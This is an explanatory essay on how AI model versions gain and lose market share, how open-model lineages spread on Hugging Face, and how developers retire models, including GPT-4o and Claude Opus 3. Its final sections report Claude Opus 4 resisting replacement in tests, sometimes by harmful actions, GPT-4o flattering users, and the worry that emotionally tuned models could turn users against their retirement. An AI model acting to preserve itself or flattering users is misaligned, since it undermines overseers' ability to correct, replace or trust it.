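The estimate also gives a rough idea of how much market share a developer would lose by accepting lower capability for safety. Suppose a safety measure lowered a version's benchmark capability by 0.1 standard deviations, which is about five weeks of progress at the frontier. With everything else equal, a version with a small share would lose about a quarter of it, because e^(−2.74 × 0.1) is 0.76. That is a large loss, though a developer could recover by releasing its next version a few weeks sooner. In this model, a safety measure that didn't affect capability wouldn't reduce the version's share. The model leaves out flattery, candour and most other traits that benchmarks don't measure, so it can't be used to predict which of them would drive customers away.

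### Falling shares and steady revenue

A version can lose nearly all of its share with little loss of revenue. Among frontier versions that customers could still buy after a year, the median version's revenue fell by only 8%, while its share of token use fell by 91%. Over the same period, paid revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold. Measured in dollars, the version's absolute fitness was close to 1, but its relative fitness was very low.

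However, OpenRouter grew unusually fast. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if the market had grown only as fast as the total revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic, the median version's revenue would have dropped by 67% to 78%. The calculation also leaves out versions that developers had already withdrawn, which, like OpenRouter's fast growth, makes income look steadier.

The difference between amount and share also helps explain a result of Fradkin's that seems to conflict with the depreciation study. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, its use climbed quickly, but no comparable model lost tokens. Fradkin concluded that some releases expand the market instead of taking customers from rivals. Over the three months he studied, daily use of OpenRouter grew from about 50 billion tokens to more than 250 billion. A rival whose daily token count stayed the same would have lost four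 fifths of its share without losing its existing customers, because nearly all the new business went elsewhere.

### Tokens and dollars

Open-weight models have a much larger share of tokens than of spending. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied 100 trillion tokens of traffic and found that open models handled about a third of traffic by late 2025. Chinese open models grew from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens to nearly 30% in some weeks. No single open model dominated by late 2025, whereas two DeepSeek models had accounted for more than half of all open-model use a year earlier.

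Their figures for two popular models show how much token use and spending can differ. Customers paid an average of $1.94 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, and $0.39 for DeepSeek V3, an open one. Claude processed about twice as many tokens but brought in almost ten times as much money. If every closed model had cost as much as Claude and every open one as little as DeepSeek, the open models' third of the tokens would have produced only about 9% of the spending.

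Revenue on OpenRouter has remained concentrated among a few model versions and developers. In the median week, the top ten versions accounted for 88% of customer spending. In the last year of the detailed records, only three developers had more than a 5% share. Anthropic had the most revenue in 106 of 116 weeks.

Each measure has its own distortion. A developer can raise its token count by giving a model away, and free versions accounted for a third of the matched tokens in the first half of 2025. Agents also use many tokens, partly because they reread the same material at each step. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) reports that requests in which a model called an outside tool grew from almost nothing in 2024 to 52% of OpenRouter's tokens by April 2026. These requests' share of spending rose more slowly, because repeated text is cheap to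 process and companies sent much of the work to cheaper models. Measured by tokens, a version that gains customers who run agents can therefore appear to spread much faster than one that gains the same number of customers who ask short questions.

Customer spending is a better guide to funding for the next version, but less so for open models. Most of the money customers spend on an open model goes to the companies that host it, so its developer may receive little even when use is heavy. Revenue also doesn't measure other ways an open model spreads, such as through versions that other people derive from it.

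The two studies also differ on how much price matters. Aubakirova and colleagues found that a model costing 10% less was used only 0.5% to 0.7% more, and inferred that customers are not very sensitive to price. But they did not compare models of equal quality, and expensive models tend to be better, which hides the effect of price. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted for capability and other features, a 10% lower price was associated with about 7% more use, and their other methods gave larger effects. A lower price seems to help a model spread, although it can't make up for a large gap in ability.

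### Versions fade faster than developers

Anthropic kept its long lead by releasing new versions, even though individual Claude versions lost customers about as fast as its rivals' versions did. This raises the question of what customers are selecting. Eight of the 30 frontier versions that entered the market during the period with detailed records were Anthropic's. The median Anthropic version appeared a week after a rival's frontier release.

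Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how long a developer's advantage lasts when the developer keeps releasing new versions. After a release that put a developer well ahead, its lead in capability shrank by 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, whereas a single version's revenue share fell by 3.2 log points a year. The developer's extra revenue did not measurably decline within a year, although that estimate is very imprecise.

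At least among the leading developers on OpenRouter, the successors of widely used versions tend to be widely used themselves. This is evidence for the part of Lewontin's test that resemblance alone could not settle. Successors might inherit the data and methods that make each version capable, or they might inherit a trusted name and software that customers have already adapted to Claude, and the sales records don't show which. With so few leading developers, one company's good management could also account for much of the pattern.

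A developer keeps its advantage only if it keeps improving its models. By the Red Queen formula, a leading developer with 27% of the market would lose about 87% of its share in a year if it stopped releasing models while its rivals continued. Even if every closed-model company stopped at once, each would lose about 40% to open models and other alternatives that kept improving. A developer can choose what kind of model to release next, but has little freedom to stop improving them.

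### Customers who use several models, and customers who stay

Customers can use more than one model. In April 2025, users of the coding applications Cline and Roo Code relied most on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but also made heavy use of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek and the older Claude 3.5. Fradkin found similar mixtures in two chat applications. Customers can therefore switch to a new version for one kind of task and keep an older version for the rest, so several versions can stay in use at once.

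Account records suggest that many customers have a clear favourite model. Borri and colleagues report that 60% of OpenRouter accounts had used at least two models, but the median account sent 93% of its tokens to one. The median account had been active on only three days, so the 93% figure reflects many people who barely used the service and is weak evidence about the large customers who account for most of the revenue.

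Some customers also stay with a version long after its share has collapsed. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by the month they first tried a model. About 40% of those who started with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using it in the fifth month, a far higher share than among those who started later. The researchers call this the "Glass Slipper" effect, in which customers build their systems around the first model that solves their problem and then see little reason to move.

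These results are compatible with a half-life of twelve weeks. The retention figures count anyone who came back in a given month, however little they used the model, so a customer who kept it for one old task and sent all new work elsewhere would still count as retained. The explanation is also only a hypothesis. Early users may be more active than later ones, and so return more often to any model they try.

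Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the most heavily used models on the platform, even though every group of its users left quickly. The version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that customers could get lost users just as fast, although a specially tuned version had ranked second in Arena's votes.

*State of AI* also has a commercial interest behind it, since its authors work for OpenRouter and for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies. OpenRouter earns money when customers buy many models through one service, and the study concludes that customers benefit from doing so. Its advice to developers and investors deserves more caution than its token counts, which are probably reliable because Borri and colleagues worked with the account records under licence and describe similar growth.

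### Buyers missing from the data

Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI tokens. More than 80% of its traffic in the 2025 study was in English, and programmers are heavily overrepresented. Its customers have also chosen a service whose main attraction is that they can switch models easily, so they are likely to abandon an ageing version faster than most companies would.

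*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the market by combining OpenRouter's data with records from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that also sells access to models. Three of the four authors work for Microsoft or Amazon, which both compete in this market. Customers who buy access through such marketplaces are still only part of the demand for AI.

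The depreciation study doesn't include large companies with negotiated contracts. A bank that has spent months testing a version on its own documents won't replace it just because a slightly better one is released. Zhang and colleagues expect versions to lose ground more slowly among such customers, but they don't have the data to say how much more slowly.

The data also exclude the developers' own consumer applications, such as ChatGPT, where most people encounter AI. Zhang and colleagues expect use of old versions to decline there at least as fast as on OpenRouter, because the developer usually changes the default model on the day it releases a new one. The decline might look the same on a graph, but the developer's choice of default would have caused it, even among people who were happy with the old version.

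## Records of descent among openly published models

OpenRouter's sales records miss much of how open models spread, because people can download published weights and alter them without paying anyone. Many share the results on Hugging Face and name the model they started from. Therefore, only open models have extensive public records of descent.

The original developer does little of this copying. Alibaba's Qwen team made only 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on one's own computer, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises a report Hugging Face published in August. A developer chooses what to publish, in which sizes and under which licence. After that, other people decide which weights to copy and change, and the developer can't retire those weights.

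### Family trees built from labels

Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg collected the metadata of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Metadata are short labels that give a model's licence, languages, task and other properties. Uploaders can use one of these labels to name a model's parent and state how the new model differs from it. The child may be a fine-tune, a merge, an adapter (a small set of extra weights) or a quantisation (a copy with less precise numbers, which needs less memory). Linking each child to its declared parent produces a family tree.

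IBM's Granite 3.1 has a family tree of 147 models over five generations. The base model had 18 children, of which 5 were fine-tunes and 13 quantisations. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own. Some other trees are nearly 40 generations deep.

The researchers treated each model's metadata as its DNA. They counted how often each term appeared, gave rare terms more weight, and scored the similarity of each pair of models from 0 (no terms in common) to 1 (the same terms in the same proportions). The score compares descriptions, so two models with identical labels could still behave very differently.

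Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs. But fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite, because two siblings would differ by both sets of changes, while a parent and its fine-tune would differ by only one. Laufer and colleagues infer that fine-tunes tend to change in the same direction.

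Suppose that a fraction *m* of a model's children change a trait, all in the same way. A child matches its parent with probability 1 − *m*. Two siblings match if both changed or neither did, which has probability *m*² + (1 − *m*)². Siblings therefore match each other more often than they match their parent only if *m* is more than one half. If *m* is 0.8, siblings match 68% of the time, and parent and child 20%. If *m* is 0.15, siblings match 74.5% of the time, and parent and child 85%.

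Licences changed in 15% of the recorded inheritances and tasks in 23%. Unless those changes were concentrated in a few families, other labels must account for most of the result. One may be the label that names the parent, which all siblings share and the parent lacks. If the researchers left it in, it would make siblings look more alike whatever else had changed. The pattern also appeared in the model cards, the documents that describe each model, but automatic templates could have the same effect there.

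### Whether the drifts show selection

Three labels or documents changed in a consistent direction from parent to child. For each change, the last column gives an explanation that would hold even if the change didn't make a model more successful.

| Trait | Usual change | Explanation without selection |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | From restrictive company licences to permissive ones | Families start under company licences, so changes lead away from them |
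| Language | From many languages to English | Uploaders list only the language they trained on |
| Documentation | Model card about half as long | Companies write long cards, and fine-tuning software writes short ones |

Laufer and colleagues describe these drifts as responses to environmental pressures. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same agreement, but many uploaders label their derivatives with the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, which have no such condition. The researchers suggest that market and behavioural pressures towards openness outweigh the fear of legal enforcement.

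In the Price equation, however, all three drifts count as transmission, because they are differences between parents and children. Selection would require Gemma derivatives labelled Apache 2.0 to attract more downloads or descendants than those that keep Google's licence, and the study does not make that comparison.

The direction of the licence changes is also less informative than it looks. Hardly anyone but Google has a reason to start a family under the Gemma licence. Gemma's descendants can only change licence by moving away from it, so even uploaders who picked a new licence at random would produce a strong drift away from the Gemma licence. The drift would be stronger if a popular fine-tuning program filled in a permissive licence by default.

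The language labels may exaggerate the change. Someone who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English questions will probably list only English, although the model may still answer in French. Demand could well explain why so many people train for English, but it would then be influencing what they decide to make, before any version has gained or lost users.

Shorter documentation is the least likely of the three to be an advantage. About 30% of derivatives have cards labelled as automatically generated, which suggests that people were saving effort. In the study's only comparison of documentation with success, more documentation went with more downloads. Models with a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes them easier to cite, had 29 times as many downloads as those without. This doesn't prove that a DOI attracts users, since the owners of popular models have more reason to request one.

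### Which families people copy

Hugging Face records each model's downloads, likes and number of derivatives, any of which could serve as a measure of fitness. All three are very unevenly distributed. By the end of July 2026 the site had 2.96 million public models. The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of them accounted for 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads each.

Which models count as fittest also depends on the measure. Only one model is among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts text into numbers for uses such as search, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months but only 5,156 likes in total. Likes go mostly to large new models soon after release, so they reflect excitement more than use.

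The August figures for whole families come from eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026), and those for Google's derivatives come from a passage of the report that Constellation Research quotes.

| Developer or family | Derivatives on Hugging Face | Downloads, January–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen | 151,448 | 2,045 million |
| Google | 82,506 | 418 million |
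| Meta | About 58,000 | 227 million |

Qwen has less than twice as many derivatives as Google but almost five times as many downloads. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Qwen was gaining 180 to 210 derivatives a day and had more than 170,000 by the end of November. Alibaba's own count was already above 300,000 in August.

Such counts depend heavily on what qualifies as a derivative. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) left out repackaged copies, such as GGUF files, and any model with five or fewer downloads. By this stricter count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while the share of Meta's Llama models fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%. Converting the same weights to different formats therefore does not fully explain Qwen's lead.

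Downloads are a less exact measure. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so a program that fetches a model for a nightly test adds a download each time, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million people adds only one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used the site's internal logs, which remove duplicates, because the public counts are less precise.

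Hugging Face attributes Qwen's popularity among developers to regular releases, a wide range of sizes and permissive licences. The sizes clearly matter. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than all the models from six rival developers combined. The licence may matter too, since Qwen overtook the more restrictively licensed Llama. Qwen's overtaking of Llama is better evidence of selection for permissive licences than the drift within families, because it compares how fast families grew. But Qwen also differed from Llama in quality, sizes and timing, so how much the licence contributed is unknown. Alibaba made all of these choices, but their effect on Qwen's spread depended on the people who copied it.

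### Old weights that stay in use

Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, and none from 2026. Many programs automatically download a particular small model, and their owners have little reason to replace it while it works.

An ageing model family can do poorly on one measure and well on another, as Llama did. In January 2025, Llama models handled 37.4% of the open-model tokens that Lambert and Brand tracked on OpenRouter. A year later, none of them was among the ten most used open models there, and Llama's recorded share was zero. Yet people downloaded Llama models another 152 million times between September 2025 and March 2026. Llama also still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives, although Meta had released few models in the previous year.

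A developer might well retire a closed version that paying customers had abandoned, to free its chips for a newer one. Llama's remaining users supply their own chips, so Meta's priorities hardly affect them. If an open model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version, but the old weights and their derivatives stay in circulation until their owners replace them.

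### Inferring descent from answers and weights

Uploaders don't always declare a model's parent truthfully. Someone who breaks a licence may hide where a model came from, and someone else may falsely claim to have made the ancestor of a successful model. Laufer and colleagues relied on these declarations, and they counted different sizes of the same release as separate families because each size had its own base model.

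Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, inferred relationships from what models write, so their method also works on closed models. They took 128 fragments of text from tests of mathematics or programming and had each model continue every fragment 32 times. In their analogy, a fragment is a gene and the first four characters of the continuation are an allele, one of the gene's variants. They then measured how similar two models were with a formula from population genetics:

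similarity = sum of *P*₁*P*₂ ÷ √(sum of *P*₁² × sum of *P*₂²)

Here *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities that the two models assign to a given continuation, and the sums run over all continuations of all fragments. Suppose there is one fragment with two possible continuations. Model A chooses them 75% and 25% of the time, and model B chooses them 25% and 75% of the time. The similarity is 0.375 ÷ 0.625 = 0.6. The genetic distance is minus the natural logarithm of the similarity, or 0.51. It would be 0 if the two models assigned the same probabilities.

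A standard algorithm turns the distances between models, measured by comparing their answers, into a tree. For five models from the Mistral family, the branches matched the known history. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, the trees generally grouped known relatives together. But similar answers can also come from similar training data, and the trees have no root, so they don't show which model came first.

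An investigator who has the models' weights can test a claim that one model descends from another. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) subtract the suspected child's weights from the parent's. They add the difference to the weights the parent had before its own training, which produces a third model that represents what fine-tuning changed. They give all three models the same test inputs. If the claim is true, the knowledge the child retained and the knowledge the third model captured should together match the parent's.

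Shang and colleagues report that the method reliably verified descent among image classifiers, image generators and language models, even when someone had tried to disguise it. Under their theorem, the match is necessary for descent, so a mismatch is stronger evidence against a claim of descent than a match is for one. An investigator needs the weights of both models and the parent's starting weights, which a company may release only if a court requires it.

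### Researchers as the selectors of designs

Developers also inherit network designs, often from published papers rather than from a parent model. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) treats researchers as the environment that selects these designs through their intuitions, choice of benchmarks and peer review. It compiles 935 ablation experiments from 161 papers. In an ablation, researchers remove or alter one component of a network and measure the change in performance, much as a geneticist might disable a gene.

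Removing a whole component made performance worse in 68% of 568 cases, made little difference in 19% and improved it in 13%. The distribution of effects was similar in shape to that of mutations in fruit flies and yeast, although only 1% to 6% of the mutations in Spiro's biological comparisons were beneficial. Spiro attributes the higher share of improvements to people choosing which changes to try, and the similar shape to the range of workable designs.

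The 13% figure is doubtful. None of the 140 removal experiments that Spiro collected by hand was beneficial, so every beneficial removal came from the experiments that a language model extracted from papers. Spiro concludes that the manual collection missed beneficial removals. But the language model could also have misread some results, for example by treating a higher error rate as an improvement.

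Spiro acknowledges that published experiments may overrepresent successful designs and that other modular systems, such as ordinary software, might produce a similar distribution. He also had to reconstruct most of the biological data from summary statistics. Researchers choose which designs to reuse, but the ablations measure benchmark performance, not how many later models adopted a component.

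### Merging and borrowing between families

Fourteen design features in Spiro's catalogue appeared independently three to five times. He calls these counts upper limits, because researchers read one another's papers and may have borrowed ideas without saying so. A good idea in one model family can therefore spread to competing families within months, whereas a useful mutation in one animal species rarely reaches another.

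Companies also build directly on their rivals' weights. Most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article on Hugging Face's August report. Some companies had fine-tuned the models, but others had only converted them to a new format or adapted them to particular chips. A count by publisher would list all of these models as American despite their Chinese ancestry.

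Merges make ancestry harder to count, even within a family. Suppose someone merges a medical and a legal version of Qwen, and the result has 1,000 derivatives. Crediting each parent with all 1,000 counts every derivative twice. Biologists can credit each parent of an animal with half because it gets about half its genes from each, but a merge may take 90% of its weights from one parent. When Laufer and colleagues measured the size and depth of their trees, they used only the parent listed first, which may depend only on the order in which the uploader typed the names. They excluded merges from their comparison of siblings. Merges were still rare in their data, but they expect that nearly all models could end up in one connected network if merging becomes popular.

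Through distillation, a model can get its weights from one model and much of its behaviour from another. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on answers from its own R1 model. Their weights descend from Qwen and Llama, but much of their way of reasoning came from R1. If they had also learned to flatter users from R1's answers, the trait would have entered both families, and correcting R1 afterwards would not have removed it from either.

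## How developers decide which models to release, feed and retire

A developer can retire a closed model by no longer serving it, but it cannot withdraw open weights that are already in circulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral publish the dates on which they stop serving each version. In their study of depreciation, Zhang and colleagues compared these dates for 141 versions with sales records from OpenRouter. The median version had been on sale for eleven months when its developer gave final notice of retirement, and service ended at sixteen months. By the time of the notice, its revenue share had fallen to a fortieth of its peak, and it had earned 88% of its lifetime revenue on the platform.

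### Why late retirement looks like tracking

The timing of retirements is consistent with developers following competition, in the sense that they keep the models customers keep using. Customers leave a version before the developer retires it. The median retired version stayed on sale for another eight months after its share had fallen below a tenth of its peak.

However, OpenRouter as a whole was growing so fast that some of these versions may still have been earning well when the notice came. If their developers retired them to free chips for better-selling versions, they were still responding to demand.

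The timing of retirements can't prove that developers watch sales, because versions lose share so quickly that a developer following a fixed calendar would leave much the same record as one that tracked demand. The median version lost 90% of its peak share within six months. Microsoft's cloud service schedules models for retirement 18 months after launch, with some exceptions. Google retired two successive versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro exactly a year after releasing them, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*.

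We would learn more by knowing whether developers keep a version in service longer when its customers stay with it longer. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company retired Claude Opus 4.1, a large and expensive model, exactly twelve months after its release but kept the small, cheap Claude Haiku 3 for 25 months. Anthropic therefore did not retire every model at the same age. But Haiku 3 may have lasted because a small model needs fewer chips and costs less to run, not because many people wanted it.

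Developers also influence the demand that they appear to follow. Once they announce a model's retirement, its customers have reason to leave, and prices, new releases and default settings also affect which models customers use. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, the share of free users who used a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering) on a given day rose from less than 1% to 7%. Among subscribers to the $20 Plus plan, it rose from 7% to 24%, according to figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Willison (2025) quotes. Plus subscribers had been able to select a reasoning model for most of a year, and most hadn't. GPT-5 could switch to reasoning by itself, so the increase came largely from a change in the product rather than in users' preferences.

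OpenAI also moves ChatGPT workspaces for companies and universities to its newest models automatically. An organisation that needs an older model has to turn on access to it, and can do so only for a limited time, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

### Retirement schedules at three developers

The three largest American developers of closed models give customers different amounts of warning before retiring a model. The policies below apply to the API, the service through which other companies' software sends requests to a model.

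| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median service life | 18 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| Notice before retirement | At least 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised ones, sometimes 2 weeks for previews | At least 60 days | In 2026, from the same day to more than three months |
| Later requests to the old version | Fail | Fail | Fail, or go to a newer version automatically |

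Developers retire models much sooner from their own apps than from their APIs. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after its release, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI plans to keep it in the API until April 2027, nearly 17 months after release. API customers have built software on a particular version and would have to test a replacement, whereas ChatGPT users can switch models without testing anything. This difference probably reflects the work of switching more than any difference in how much the two groups liked GPT-5.1.

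Developers seldom cite falling demand as a reason for retiring models. Anthropic says it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". OpenAI told customers in a 2026 email, which one of them copied into the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, that it was retiring models to improve reliability and simplify model selection.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in line with their number. One reason is that each version needs its own weights loaded on chips, ready for the next request. Suppose a version needs at least 64 chips to be reliably available, and its customers kept 6,400 busy at its peak. If requests fall to a thousandth of that level, they need only 6.4 chips, but the developer still has to reserve 64. Nine tenths of that capacity is then idle, and each answer costs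 about ten times as much as before. Low demand therefore gives the developer a reason to retire the version, even if it never states that reason.

Google has recently begun replacing models within weeks of releasing them. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026 at an introductory price that was to last until the end of the year. On 8 October, 56 days after the release, Google deprecated the model and began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon as its most capable model on 13 October. Nine weeks later, on 15 December, it will start sending Argon's requests to a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and charging Carbon's price, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Google warns that Carbon may use more tokens on difficult tasks, which could raise customers' bills.

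Automatic routing creates demand for a model's successor. When Google routed requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October, the model's fitness, measured in tokens, rose without any additional customer choosing it. Customers can still leave for a rival, and Google presumably expects most of them to like the newer model. But anyone who measures fitness by token counts would mistake Google's decision for the customers'.

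Google retired Gemini 2.5 Pro more slowly. In late 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed June 2026 as its earliest shutdown date, and by May 2026 Google Cloud had moved the date to October. In September, Google closed the model to anyone who had not already used it, saying that this would protect capacity for existing work and new applications. Some customers objected, including one who wrote "We are still relying on Gemini 2.5 Pro" in the forum thread *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*. On 1 December, more than 17 months after the model's release, Google began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

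Google may have granted the postponements because some customers still depended on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But after it stopped accepting new customers for the model, only existing customers could increase their use, so any later decline would be poor evidence of market demand.

### GPT-4o: removal, return and retirement

GPT-4o is the best documented case of a developer and its customers disagreeing about a model's future. OpenAI released it in May 2024 and made it the default in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. OpenAI wanted to simplify the choice of models for about 700 million weekly users, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025).

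Users protested within hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that one complaint on Reddit received 10,000 upvotes. Altman soon announced that Plus subscribers could return to GPT-4o. Roth's *OpenAI Reintroduces GPT-4o in ChatGPT After User Backlash Over GPT-5* quotes him as saying that OpenAI would "watch usage" when deciding how long to offer older models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called the removal "a miss". Within about a week, GPT-4o was back in the main menu for all paying customers, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

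OpenAI had overridden demand to simplify its product, and it gave in almost at once. When it promised to watch usage, it was promising to track demand instead. But GPT-4o did not compete with the newer models on equal terms after that. Free users couldn't choose it, and by early 2026 subscribers had to select it from a submenu in every new chat. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that from September 2025, ChatGPT could also move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, whichever one the user had selected.

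On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, only fifteen days later. Its reasons were that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that GPT-4o's users had asked for, and that just 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity because it is a share of all users, and only paying users could select the model. If one user in twenty pays, for example, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the choice. The Wall Street Journal estimated that the 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people, in an article that To Vima republished as *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*.

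The same article gives a reason that OpenAI's announcement left out. People briefed on the decision said that OpenAI officials had described GPT-4o's potential for harm in internal meetings as difficult to contain and had preferred to move users to safer models. Lawyers for people who say the model harmed them allege that it put engagement ahead of safety. OpenAI had already withdrawn a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered users.

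So OpenAI retired GPT-4o when its use was low, but the company had helped to make it low. It also overrode the people who still wanted the model, at least partly for their own protection. The published figures can't show how many people would have chosen GPT-4o if it had remained as easy to find as GPT-5.2.

### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

Users campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o, and two studies have analysed their posts on X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% of them expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One person who ran a creative business called the model a partner and its sudden removal a huge blow. Posts about losing the freedom to choose were more likely to protest in the language of rights. Some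 users may therefore have objected to the way OpenAI removed the model as much as to the loss itself.

Wu's study is larger and runs to March 2026. It covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages, which GPT-4o mini helped to classify. About 23,000 posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, and Wu assigned up to two reasons to each:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
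| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Public interest and ethics | 25% |
| Personal support and a shared working history | 11% |

Only 2.3% of all the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. These people were not shopping for another chatbot.

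The posts in both studies are poorly representative of GPT-4o's users. Lai's came from 381 accounts, and Wu's from 6,270 accounts that averaged ten posts each, whereas perhaps hundreds of thousands of people still used the model every day. People who add a campaign's hashtag to a post probably care more than most users. The studies are good evidence of why committed users wanted GPT-4o but give little indication of how many people agreed with them.

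Many users described the newer models as cold or robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such claims and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. It also reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety problem in itself.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o prolonged its life, as OpenAI served it in ChatGPT for another six months after the protest. Inspiring attachment could help the model survive even if it did not seek this outcome or have any goals. Selection would favour this trait if developers regularly spared the models that people loved and passed their personalities on. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality. In that respect, GPT-4o influenced its successors even though customers could no longer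 use it. However, OpenAI chose which parts to carry over, and it wanted the warmth without the emotional dependence.

Shortly before GPT-4o was retired, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were trying to copy the model's behaviour themselves. They couldn't copy the weights because OpenAI has never published them. In October 2026, one campaigner proposed that OpenAI release the weights without the training data or methods, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news article. The campaigner complained that OpenAI considered GPT-4o too outdated to serve but too valuable to give away.

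Publishing GPT-4o's weights would let people run the model for as long as they were willing to, without using OpenAI's chips. It would also leave OpenAI unable to contain the harms its officials reportedly worried about.

Businesses kept their access to GPT-4o through the API, where paying developers will have had it for almost a year longer than the people who had campaigned for it. A few days after the February retirement, OpenAI removed the API version closest to the one in ChatGPT, but it continued to sell older, fixed versions. It will stop serving the last two on 14 January 2027, when the older one will have lasted 29 months, compared with OpenAI's median of 18. OpenAI gave three months' notice of that shutdown, half the minimum in its policy for general models.

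### Models that Anthropic keeps

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers future models that it uses significantly inside the company. Preserving the weights makes retirement reversible, and Anthropic describes it as a small, low-cost step. A stored model serves no customers, however, so it has no fitness by any measure of use until Anthropic runs it again.

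Anthropic gives four reasons for taking retirement seriously:

- Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable.
- Researchers want to study older models.
- Models might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced, which Anthropic considers the most speculative reason.
- Some models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 usually argued for its survival by ethical means, but took harmful actions when the test left it no other option.

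Before retiring a model, Anthropic now interviews it about its development and use and records any preferences it expresses about future models, but doesn't promise to act on them. In a trial of the process, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers were broadly neutral about its retirement and included requests for a standard interview procedure and more support for users who had grown attached to a model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published guidance for those users.

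Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic released it in March 2024 and formally retired it on 5 January 2026, but kept it available to all paying users of the Claude app and, on request, to API customers. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that many users and staff loved the model's character, and that it was the company's most aligned model at release. In its interview, Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic also gave it a newsletter.

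Anthropic's decision to keep Opus 3 available is the clearest case of a developer keeping a model that sales alone would probably not have justified. Anthropic had already deprecated Opus 3 and was retiring other old models to free capacity. It made the exception for a small group of admirers, including some of its own researchers. The company pays to serve the extra model, though it has not published how much, and it has not committed to doing the same for others. It retired Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 later in 2026.

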